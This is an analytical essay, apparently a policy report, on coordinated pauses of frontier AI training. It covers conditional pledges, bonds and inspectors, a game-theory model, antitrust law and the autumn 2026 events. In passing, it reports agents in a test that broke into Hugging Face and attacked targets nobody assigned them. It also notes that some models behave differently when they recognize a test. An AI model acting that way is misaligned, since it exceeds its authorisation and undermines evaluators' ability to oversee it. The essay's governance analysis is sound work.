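> For six months, starting 30 days after OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have all signed this promise, we will not train any model that takes more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in total. During that time, inspectors hired jointly by the five companies may enter our data centers, read our training records and publish their findings. We have placed shares worth $100 billion with a trustee. If the inspectors find that we have broken this promise, the trustee will give the shares to charity, and the other companies may resume training at once. For six months after the pause, we will not train any model with more than twice the computing power of our largest earlier one. If any of the five companies has not signed by 30 June 2027, this promise lapses.

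The limit of 10²⁶ operations matches the threshold for a frontier model in SB 53, a California law. Under every other term, the company making the promise gives something up.

Naming five companies gives each of them a veto, and it leaves Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba free to use the six months to catch up. Naming those developers too would prevent this, but would probably keep the pause from ever starting. Because the pause starts when everyone has signed, the company can't wait to see whether its rivals really stop before it stops itself, or decide at the last minute that the danger has passed.

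The limit on training would end any large run in progress. The immediate loss might be smaller than it sounds, because a company like Anthropic could use some of the idle machines to meet customer demand. The delay would cost more. By the same reasoning as for a paid pause, six months would cost the owners about 5% of the value of their shares if everyone stopped. A shorter pause would be easier to agree on but would achieve less.

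Inspectors who move between five competitors could carry secrets from one to another, even by accident. The penalty must also be large enough to outweigh the gain from cheating. If a secret six-month lead would raise Anthropic's value of about $1.62 trillion by 5%, cheating would gain it $81 billion. If inspectors would catch it nine times in ten, the penalty must be at least $90 billion. Few companies could put up that much cash, so the promise uses shares.

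The limit on the first runs after the pause is meant to answer Hassabis's point about chips. It would require the largest sacrifice from whichever company had the most new machines arriving. The expiry date requires almost no sacrifice. It gives hesitant rivals a deadline, and it protects the company from being bound by a final signature years later, when it may have fallen behind or the limit may have lost its meaning.

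### Stopping without waiting for the others

Some people think it is a mistake to wait for rivals before pausing. After Anthropic published its June essay, a critic proposed that the company stop improving its models for three months, put all its resources into safety, let outsiders verify this, and ask the other laboratories to join. On this view, a company that believed its own warnings had a moral duty to stop.

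The argument rests mainly on what such a pause would signal. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had held back a model called Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at finding security flaws. Within weeks, organizations with access had used it to find more than ten thousand serious flaws, according to Anthropic. Withholding the model alarmed governments, and the head of Germany's information security agency called for a German AI safety institute. Giving up revenue is more convincing than publishing an essay, and pausing all development would be more convincing still. It would also put pressure on Altman and Hassabis, who had both spoken well of slowing down together.

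Critics of the idea replied that Mythos was a special case. The danger was specific, outsiders understood it, and Anthropic could reduce it in a few months by helping companies fix their software. A pause over the general risk of losing control of AI would have no natural end. If Anthropic resumed after three months without solving the problem, governments might conclude that the alarm was false. A company can probably make this gesture only once, so it might be better to save it until researchers at other laboratories are more worried. Some also thought that Anthropic would have more influence over governments and rivals if it kept growing.

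The company wrote that pausing alone was "achievable immediately" but would accomplish much less than a joint pause, because it would only change who was in front. How quickly that would happen depends on how far behind the others are. In May a commenter on an online forum estimated the gap using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The best public model, from OpenAI, scored 160. Meta's best scored 155 and xAI's 154, and the top score had been rising by 13.6 points a year. After allowing for the models' release dates, the commenter put Meta and xAI two to five months behind. A three-month pause could therefore erase most of a leader's lead over them, and a year-long pause would erase all of it unless they paused too.

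Since OpenAI held the top score, a pause by Anthropic alone might not have delayed the public frontier. The index also can't measure unreleased models, so Anthropic may have been further ahead than it appeared.

Anthropic also had a lot to lose. It was preparing to go public and was already worth almost $1 trillion, according to Fortune. The proposal's author thought a pause might even attract investors, because Anthropic's business had not obviously suffered when it resisted the Pentagon's demands over the use of its models. That seems optimistic, because customers can admire a company for refusing a government contract and keep using its models, but they will eventually leave if it stops improving them.

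The critic also argued that Anthropic would lose nothing that matters by stopping. If making AI safe is easy, whoever leads will manage it, since nobody wants to lose control of their own system. If it is extremely hard, Anthropic will fail too, so it makes no difference who leads. This argument leaves out a middle case, in which a careful developer could solve the problem but a careless one would fail. Anthropic's whole strategy is a bet on that case. Someone who thinks it unlikely should want Anthropic to stop, while someone who thinks it likely, and trusts Anthropic to be the careful developer, has a reason to want it in the lead.

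If the leading developer paused briefly on its own, it would at least learn whether it was in an assurance game, where rivals respond by pausing too, or a prisoner's dilemma, where they take advantage of the pause. It would lose up to three months. The delay that Anthropic announced in the autumn was a much weaker test, because it applied only to pretraining, and smaller experiments continued.

### The researchers' version

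Employees could make conditional promises as well as chief executives. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, proposes that researchers pledge to stop working on improving AI models for at least a set number of months, once a set number of employees at every frontier laboratory have signed the same pledge. They could take unpaid leave, go on holiday, walk out against company policy, or come to work but work only on safety.

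The idea came partly from biologists who agreed to stop working towards mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things, because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe. A survey would first find out which terms researchers could accept. A website would then collect signers' real names, verify where they worked, and keep the names secret unless the pledge took effect. Meanwhile, it would publish the number of signers at each laboratory without naming the laboratory.

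A promise to pause if others do is an assurance contract, a pledge that takes effect only when enough people have signed it. Crowdfunding works the same way when backers pay only if a project reaches its target. Suppose a pledge to stop work requires 300 signers at each of three companies, and 450 people have signed at Anthropic, 320 at OpenAI and 299 at Google DeepMind. All 1,069 signers keep working because Google DeepMind is one signature short. One more signature there would commit all 1,070 to stop, while another thousand at Anthropic would have no effect.

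The threshold removes the fear of walking out alone. It doesn't remove the temptation to let others do it, because a researcher who doesn't sign gets the benefit of the pause and keeps the salary. Someone who weighs only their own costs and benefits will sign if

*chance of tipping it × benefit ≥ (chance of tipping it + chance it happens anyway) × cost*

Suppose a walkout would cost a researcher $200,000 in lost pay and career risk. They think there is a 1% chance that their signature will decide whether it happens, and a 20% chance that it will happen without them. They should sign only if the pause is worth at least $4.2 million to them. Someone who thinks a pause might save their children's lives could easily value it that highly, but most people would have to feel strongly about it to do so.

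If the researcher knew that their own laboratory was one signature short and the others had enough, the same pause would need to be worth only $200,000. The published tallies could provide this push near the end, but they don't name the laboratories. This protects signers from their employers, but a researcher who sees 450, 320 and 299 can't tell whether their own laboratory is the one that is short, and so has less reason to sign.

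One remedy, which the economist Alexander Tabarrok devised for assurance contracts in general, is to pay the signers if the threshold is not met. At $1,000 per signer, a donor would pay a little over $1 million in the worst case in the example. People who expected the pledge to fail would then have a reason to sign, which would make it more likely to succeed. But some might sign for the money and keep working if the pledge took effect. The only penalty for that in the original proposal is embarrassment when the names become public.

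### Why people might not sign

According to the proposal, fear of dismissal will probably keep many people from signing. About two-thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States were educated abroad, and those on an H-1B work visa would have 60 days to find another sponsor if they lost their job. Chinese researchers might face punishment beyond dismissal. The website could also leak. It has to check each signer's employment without alerting the employer, and the author knows of no risk-free way to do this. Other researchers think that their own work is harmless, or that AI's benefits outweigh its dangers.

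The employees who threatened to leave OpenAI in November 2023 showed that staff can organize within days, but they had job offers from Microsoft and stood to keep the value of their shares. A researcher who joined this walkout could end up without a job and lose the value of their shares.

The proposal lists seven laboratories, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. If each had an independent 50% chance of reaching the threshold, the chance of all succeeding would be about one in eight for three laboratories and less than one in a hundred for seven. The odds are probably better than that, because success at one laboratory would encourage the others. A percentage of technical staff would be a more sensible threshold than 300 people, which might be impossible to reach at a small laboratory and too low at a large one. At a company with 3,000 technical staff, a threshold of 300 would leave nine out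 of ten at work.

It is also uncertain how much a walkout would slow development. A commenter suggested that progress might depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The proposal's author replied that laboratories still need their people but may not for much longer. Anthropic said in June that people there still chose which problems to work on, even though Claude wrote most of the code. Each person therefore directs far more work than before, so losing a few hundred could slow progress severely. But the colleagues who stayed could also use Claude to do the missing work, and they will be able to do more of it as the models improve.

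### A petition that binds nobody

In July, two months after the proposal, AI employees did sign a joint petition to the US government, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which eventually had 1,386 signatories. It calls for international work on the technology and institutions that a deliberate slowdown would require, but not for a slowdown itself.

That number is well above the 900 in the example, but the petition has no threshold and doesn't require anyone who signed it to stop work under any circumstances. Signing was also much safer, because Amodei, Pachocki, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao all signed, so employees at their companies were hardly going against their own leaders.

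The signatories also disagreed about what they wanted. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the OpenAI researcher Joshua Achiam didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Neither man seems likely to resign over the issue.

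The petition may still make a binding pledge easier to organize. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Common knowledge means that people share a belief and know that the others share it. This matters in an assurance game because each player's willingness to pause depends on what they expect the others to do. Schulman also wanted laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. The petition's published signatories would be the obvious people to ask first in the survey that the May proposal calls for.

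## A written pausing contract between rivals

Rival companies could write a pause into a contract with a penalty for breaking it, whereas a petition leaves its signers free to carry on. The usual starting point is *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under their scheme, the companies stop when a test shows that one company's model has become dangerous, rather than on an agreed date.

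The legal researcher Nicholas Felstead (2025) sets out the steps of such a contract in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. An evaluator tests each company's most capable models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, and publishes no related research. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same. During the pause, researchers study the dangerous ability and put safeguards in place. Work resumes once the models meet certain safety thresholds.

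Alaga and Schuett offer four versions, which differ in what obliges a developer to pause. The last column gives Felstead's view of the legal risk in the United States, where competition law is called antitrust law.

| Version | What obliges a developer to pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing except public pressure | Low |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with its rivals | High |
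| Mutual auditor | A separate contract with an auditor that its rivals also use | Lower, but real |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None |

The voluntary version is legally safe but weak, because each developer decides alone. A law would bind everyone, but developers can't pass one. That leaves the two middle versions, which companies could sign as contracts among themselves.

A contract with this kind of trigger is easier to accept than a six-month pause, because a developer gives up nothing until a model fails. But the trigger gives a leading developer a reason to test late or choose easy tests, since a failure would stop its own work and show its rivals how far it has got. A company that has fallen behind has the opposite incentive, because if its model fails, it loses little and the leaders have to freeze their similar models. The auditor should therefore choose the tests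 and the dates.

Test results can also be unclear, which is partly why Anthropic gave up its own pledge to pause. A contract could treat a result that stays unclear for 30 days as a failure, which would push developers to produce better evidence. They would probably resist this term more than any other.

### What the contract has to define

The rivals would first have to define the activity they are restricting. "Training" is too vague, because it covers several methods. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model earns rewards for completing tasks, and they may also train it on another model's answers. If a contract restricted only pretraining, as Anthropic's delay in the autumn did, developers would shift computing power to the other methods. The contract would also not cover a company that did no training but used thousands of copies of its best unreleased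 model to design the next one. A limit on all the computing power a company uses for research would cover these cases, but inspectors would then have to distinguish research from serving customers, which uses the same machines.

A limit on computing power also becomes less strict as training methods improve. If better methods tripled the efficiency of training every year, then after a six-month pause, a training run at the limit would match one that needed about 1.7 times as much computing at the start. Capability tests measure the danger more directly, but they can be run only once the model exists, and some models behave differently when they recognize a test. A sensible contract would limit computing during the pause and use tests to decide when the pause ends.

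A pooled fund could pay the inspectors, as it would pay the supervisors in *Who Can Say No?*, and the companies could give up the right to dismiss an inspector before a fixed term ends. Technical inspection of computing sites matters most in an agreement between states, which can't count on each other's courts or employees. Companies can count to some extent on each other's employees to report cheating, because a secret training run needs many people. The contract could offer $100 million to the first person who proves that an employer is cheating.

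The length of the pause is hard to set because a fixed term lets companies wait it out without fixing anything, while a pause that lasts until the models are safe might never end. One compromise would be a pause of 90 days, which an independent panel could extend to a year at most. The companies would also want the right to resume if a developer outside the contract overtook them. Each would be tempted to claim this too early, so the panel should also decide whether it has happened.

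### The size of the bond

To make the promise costly to break, each company could post a bond, which is money that a trustee holds and the company loses if it cheats. Suppose six months of secret training is worth $30 billion, and inspectors have a 60% chance of detecting it. The compliance condition gives

bond ≥ $30 billion ÷ 0.6 = $50 billion

If the reward for informers raised the chance of detection to 90%, a bond of about $33 billion would be enough.

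A large bond is also a risk for an honest company. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest signatory 2% of the time, a $50 billion bond costs that company $1 billion on average, so it will demand a high standard of proof. But a higher standard also makes cheats harder to convict. If it cut the chance of conviction from 60% to 30%, the bond would have to double to deter cheating as strongly.

American courts might also refuse to award the money. They generally enforce a sum fixed in advance if it is a reasonable estimate of the victims' loss, but not if it is meant to deter a breach. The formula inflates the sum to make up for cheating that inspectors miss, so a judge could easily see it as a penalty. The companies could reduce this problem by having banks promise to pay as soon as the inspectors certify a breach. The accused company could still sue to get its money back, but would have to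 do without it in the meantime.

The calculation assumes that somebody can make the cheat pay. Allowing for the chance that nobody can, the condition becomes

bond ≥ gain from cheating ÷ (chance of detection × chance of collection)

With a 50% chance of collection, the required bond rises to $100 billion, and with a 10% chance, to $500 billion. As the chance approaches zero, the required bond grows without limit. A company that secretly built a vastly superior system might be able to break into the trustee's accounts, or become so important to the government that no official would enforce the contract.

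Even a bond that the trustee already holds may not deter a company that expects to gain enough by cheating. Suppose secret training also brings a 5% chance of a prize worth $10 trillion. That adds $500 billion to the expected gain, so the bond would have to be about $880 billion to deter cheating. A bond held in shares, like the $100 billion one in the promise sketched earlier, deters somewhat better than cash because the shares gain value if the cheating succeeds. But $100 billion is about 6% of Anthropic, and owners who forfeit 6% of a company that has grown tenfold are still far richer than before.

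Courts are also slow compared with a training run, which may take only a few months. Musk filed his federal suit against OpenAI in August 2024, and the jury didn't reach a verdict until May 2026. If no fine can deter a company from cheating, the only remedy that works is to stop the run. A judge can order a temporary halt long before a trial ends, but only if the rivals already have good evidence. The contract could instead let an arbitrator stop a suspicious run within two days and require the company's cloud providers to switch off the machines.

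### A model of promises with sanctions

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies whether voluntary agreements with sanctions can make a race to develop AI safer. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is doing best, so successful strategies spread. The agreements require careful development but don't require anyone to stop.

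In the model, a population of 100 developers race in pairs. Safe work costs extra and proceeds at speed 1. Unsafe work proceeds at a higher speed *s*, but if an unsafe developer wins, it loses everything with probability *r*. When the final prize is large, two results follow:

- both developers are better off working safely if *r* > 1 − 1/*s*
- without an agreement, safe work prevails only if *r* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

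The first result holds because two unsafe developers finish *s* times as fast as two careful ones, so they gain only if *s* multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster is above 1. In the main example *s* is 1.5, which puts the two thresholds at about 33% and 78%. Between those thresholds, both developers would be better off if both were careful, but the population drifts towards unsafe work.

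Han and his co-authors then let developers offer to work safely, with a commitment that takes effect only if both sides make the offer. Some developers openly refuse and race, some promise and cheat, and some work safely without signing anything. Among those who keep their promises, some punish cheats and some leave that to others. The punishers' promise is conditional, because they work unsafely whenever the other side won't sign.

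At low risk, the open racers took over the population. The punishers took over in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and at higher risk most developers worked safely without signing. In a second population, developers could punish any unsafe work but couldn't make agreements. Compared with that population, the one with agreements had less unsafe work in the dilemma zone when punishing did the punisher a lot of harm. When punishing did the punisher little harm, agreements kept developers from punishing risks that both sides were better off taking. The results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing.

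These results depend on a very strong sanction, which cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of an honest developer. The sanction works well if imposing it slows the punisher by only 0.3. If it slows the punisher by 1, the punisher comes to a standstill and some cheats survive. The institution's sanction was also less effective in the dilemma zone when it cut the cheat's speed by only 0.5, to that of an honest developer.

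No real inspector can slow a company like this unless somebody controls its machines. The developers in the model also compete in pairs and see immediately when a partner cheats, whereas a real pact would need at least five companies and would have to deal with secret training. A more serious limit is that in a disaster, an unsafe winner loses its prize but nobody else is harmed. With *s* at 1.5 and a 30% risk of disaster, the model treats racing as the better outcome for society. That may be reasonable if the disaster is a failed product, but not if it kills bystanders.

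### Is the contract legal?

The strongest agreement in the model is also the kind most likely to break American law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would forbid many ordinary business contracts, so courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, a test called the rule of reason. But a few kinds of agreement, including those between competitors to fix prices or limit output, are automatically illegal, or *per se* illegal, and companies can't defend them by giving a good reason.

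A pause is formally an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) therefore thinks a court could condemn it as a limit on output without considering its purpose. A shared auditor helps somewhat because each developer signs only with the auditor, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work.

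Courts sometimes don't automatically condemn an arrangement if it is unfamiliar, or if the industry can't exist without cooperation. Sports teams, for example, have to agree on rules before they can compete. Courts might treat a pausing contract the same way because they have little experience with one.

Safety would still be a weak defense under the rule of reason. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that the ban protected the public from cheap, dangerous engineering. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, so an industry couldn't defend restricting it by arguing otherwise.

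Felstead allows that a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them. The developers could also argue that a pause would protect competition, because a disaster would lead governments to ban frontier AI altogether and so eliminate the market. This argument has a better chance than a plain appeal to public safety, but a judge would have to believe a forecast about something that has never happened.

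The written commitments, notices, inspections and penalties that make a pause credible also make the legal problem worse because, as Felstead points out, they prove that the companies made an agreement. If the agreement is illegal, the bond may be worthless too, because courts generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts. A company caught cheating could defend itself by arguing that its promise was unlawful.

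The threat of a lawsuit may stop a deal that a court would eventually have allowed. Customers can sue for three times their losses, so if they proved that a pause had cost them $5 billion, the companies would owe $15 billion. State attorneys general can sue even if federal officials approve of the pause. The Justice Department can also bring criminal charges, and executives face up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors usually reserve criminal charges for secret cartels and would be unlikely to bring them over a published safety agreement, but a company's lawyers would still have to mention the risk. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's advice to companies considering such a deal, also lists trade secrets, export controls and directors' duties to shareholders as legal risks.

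A promise made by one company alone carries much less legal risk, because Section 1 requires an agreement. OpenAI's Charter could still cause trouble. Felstead observes that OpenAI would be acting alone if it only stopped competing with a safer rival, but assisting the rival would presumably require the rival's consent. Publicly offering to pause if rivals also pause carries some risk too. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper inserts, because its chief executive had used a public call with investors to signal how the company and its only rival could end a price war. A sincere offer to pause for safety is very different, but the company making it is also telling rivals what it will do if they cooperate.

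### Paying a rival to stay out

The best-known American case on paying a competitor to stay out of a market concerns a testosterone gel. Solvay Pharmaceuticals had a patent on the gel, and in 2006 it settled lawsuits with companies that wanted to sell generic copies. One of them, later called Actavis, agreed not to sell its version until August 2015, 65 months before the patent expired. Solvay agreed to pay it an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years. The companies said the money was for promoting the gel to doctors, but the FTC thought it was for not competing, and sued.

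In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that a settlement like this can violate antitrust law even if it keeps the rival out for no longer than the patent could have. A large, unexplained payment suggests that the patent holder doubts its patent and is sharing monopoly profits to avoid a challenge. But the Court declined to presume such payments illegal and told lower courts to apply the rule of reason. The ruling allowed the FTC to pursue its case seven years after the companies made their deal.

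A court would probably treat two AI developers less favorably than Solvay, because no patent entitles either of them to keep the other out of frontier AI. A closer precedent is *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), about two companies that sold courses for the bar exam. One agreed to leave the Georgia market in return for a share of the other's revenue, and the price of the course rose from $150 to more than $400. The Court held the agreement illegal on its face. If OpenAI paid Anthropic $10 billion to stop training models, Anthropic's customers could make much the same complaint.

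Payment from a foundation or government is easier to defend, since neither competes with the developer that stops. But to prevent holdouts, the buyer would make a single offer that takes effect only if every developer accepts. A court could treat those linked acceptances as an agreement among the developers, with the buyer as go-between.

### Ways round the problem

Before signing, the companies could ask the Justice Department to review the proposed agreement under its business review procedure. Officials may reply that they don't intend to sue, that they will sue, or that they decline to say. Even a favorable reply describes only their present intentions, and it doesn't bind states or private plaintiffs. In 2025 Felstead suggested that laboratories might not have asked because a refusal to answer would leave them more exposed than before.

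They have since had some encouragement. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust work, said in September that any frontier laboratory with a concern would get a meeting, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, an article by antitrust lawyers. The department was reportedly considering new guidance. Woodward alluded to a 2014 statement that allowed companies to share technical information about cyberattacks. That statement is a good model for sharing details of dangerous failures, but it doesn't cover agreements about the pace of development. In mid-November, several antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still calling for guidance.

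A standards body is another option, and three developers are already planning one. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, joint research and standard-setting are not automatically illegal, and participants can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. The companies could probably use the act to design a common danger test, but probably not to agree to stop when a model fails it, because the act excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product. Each company could still choose on its own to follow the standard, which would be close to Alaga and Schuett's voluntary version.

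Congress could remove the obstacle with an antitrust exemption. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests amending the research act to permit output limits that demonstrably reduce a risk, provided the process is transparent, temporary and open to review. AI companies have approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* (PYMNTS) describes Amodei's request as a narrow waiver for safety coordination and reports that even this has met resistance.

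The antitrust exemption that has advanced furthest in Congress would not cover a pause. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed letting AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year. Lawmakers were still negotiating the final bill's contents at the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and the exemption may not survive.

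Huamani and Chan report that Altman thinks OpenAI could address AI safety without waiting for legislation or an exemption. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said its talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no waiver. Both are probably right about joint testing and warnings. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, also thinks the law already allows genuine cooperation on safety. But Asianet Newsable, relaying Bloomberg, reports that the talks seemed to concern safety cooperation rather than an agreement to slow or halt development. A promise not to train the next model is harder to defend than joint testing or warnings, and Altman's remark doesn't change that.

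A government order to pause would solve the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the law aren't conspiring. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the FRONTIER Act, the main House proposal on catastrophic risk, would require developers to write risk plans, report incidents and accept outside review. It would not require them to pause. Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, was reworking it in November to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which may improve the bill's chances.

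The Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies for national defense, and gives those companies a legal defense against antitrust claims. President Trump has resisted a slowdown, so he is unlikely to use the act for a pause. But competitors may lawfully lobby together, and the Supreme Court has protected this even when the law they want would hurt their rivals. The developers could therefore write the full contract, with its tests, inspectors and time limits, and jointly ask Congress to impose it on all of them.

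### Is a pause just a cartel?

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, summed up the cartel objection when he said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". In business, a moat is whatever keeps competitors out. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, an article for the *Washington Monthly*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

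The suspicion is reasonable, because a pause could be profitable. A developer could sell customers some of the capacity it had used for research, and it wouldn't have to cut prices to compete with better new systems from its rivals. One of the Chamber's experts recalled industries' long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The danger could still be real even if a pause is profitable, just as a limit on pollution can address real harm and also raise the polluters' prices. But the potential profit is a good reason not to let the companies decide when a pause starts or how long it lasts.

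The companies couldn't easily fix this by promising to give up the extra profit. Agreeing to hold their prices down would be price-fixing, and the Supreme Court has condemned agreements on maximum prices as well as minimum ones. A government could tax the profit or regulate the prices, so a pause that protects customers also needs a public authority.

Solving the replacement problem makes the moat objection stronger. If the contract binds only the companies that sign it, outsiders can catch up, which weakens the moat but also makes the pause less effective. If a law stops outsiders as well, the pause can work, but the leaders keep their positions. Any effective pause therefore protects the leaders to some extent, though a law could limit that protection by letting smaller developers train up to the level the leaders have already reached, and by ending on a date that the leaders can't extend.

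## The slowdown proposals and the White House accord of autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026 the developers and the US government came closer to a real negotiation than ever before, though nobody exchanged signed offers. The companies published promises and requests, their rivals replied on social media, and the White House collected six signatures on a two-page document. The companies gave something up in some of these moves and got something in return in a few.

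### One promise and two requests

In his September essay, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had begun to help build its own successors and progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also alarmed him, because they had attacked targets that nobody had assigned to them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

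Amodei proposed three steps. First, every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access. They would check the developer's safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree to adopt common safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

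Anthropic committed only to the first step, immediately and without conditions, and asked governments to make its competitors do the same. The other two steps were requests to rivals and governments. Anthropic therefore gave up some secrecy in September without slowing down, and Amodei wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Starting with evaluators still makes sense, because no company should agree to a limit on its speed that nobody can check.

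Amodei wants an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability, but he also wants the United States to stay ahead of China, which limits how much time his plan can gain. In November he said that American models were generally 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If the lead is nine months, and American developers slow to half speed while Chinese developers continue at full speed, China catches up after 18 months. The Americans will have done nine months' worth of work by then, so the slowdown will have gained them nine months. A gentler slowdown would last longer but gain the same nine months, because the time gained before China catches up always equals the original lead.

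A slowdown would gain a year or two only if China slowed down as well. Amodei would try to slow China by restricting its access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and by stopping its developers from copying American models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Those measures don't need China's consent, but they give it another reason to distrust the agreement he wants in the third step.

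### How the rivals replied

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access Anthropic had offered, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. OpenAI had matched its main competitor's promise without a contract.

Amodei calls his theory of why this happens the Race to the Top. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Zvi likes this but suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's practices mainly to get the job. The theory works best for practices that attract staff or customers and cost little, such as admitting evaluators. It works badly for slowing down,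 because a company that falls behind loses customers, and its rivals have no commercial reason to copy it.

Musk first replied "Dario is right", then added that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. This comes close to rejecting the plan. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test, so withholding a product would not have stopped them. A developer can also use an unreleased model to build the next one. Withholding releases would also make it harder for rivals to see how far ahead a company was, which makes restraint harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

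Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis also supported Amodei. His support didn't bind Google DeepMind, because only Alphabet can commit the laboratory to a slower pace. President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. Without Washington and Beijing, Amodei's third step could not begin, and the second had lost the government support he thought parts of it would need.

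### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic kept its promise quickly but not completely. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026) reports that by mid-October six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, the design of the model's network. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing what they cover.

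Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and only METR is in the top one. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in that tier and is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report.

These terms were themselves negotiated. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The companies also choose their reviewers, which gives a reviewer that hopes to be invited back a reason to be lenient. Zvi concludes that the labs have done some good things but have not delivered the full access they promised.

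Six people is also very few. A security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* argued that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory and would spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents. Amodei's model for the scheme is banking, where regulators station supervisors inside large banks, but those supervisors work in teams and have decades of practice. If six people could look closely at a fifth of Anthropic's training work, and a forbidden project was equally likely to be anywhere in that work, they would have a 20% chance of finding the project. The penalty for cheating would then have to be five times the gain to deter it. There is currently no penalty, because Anthropic hasn't agreed to any limit it could break.

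The ban on evaluators seeing a model's architecture would matter if a company ever had to limit the computing power it used for training. Evaluators can use training records to check how much computing power a run used. But a better design can produce a more capable model with the same computing power, and evaluators who can't examine the design would find it harder to notice that a company was speeding up within its limit.

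After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reports. The researchers thought that help from AI explained much of the increase. A pact to limit the speed of AI development would need estimates like this for every member, made in the same way.

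### Two companies that held back

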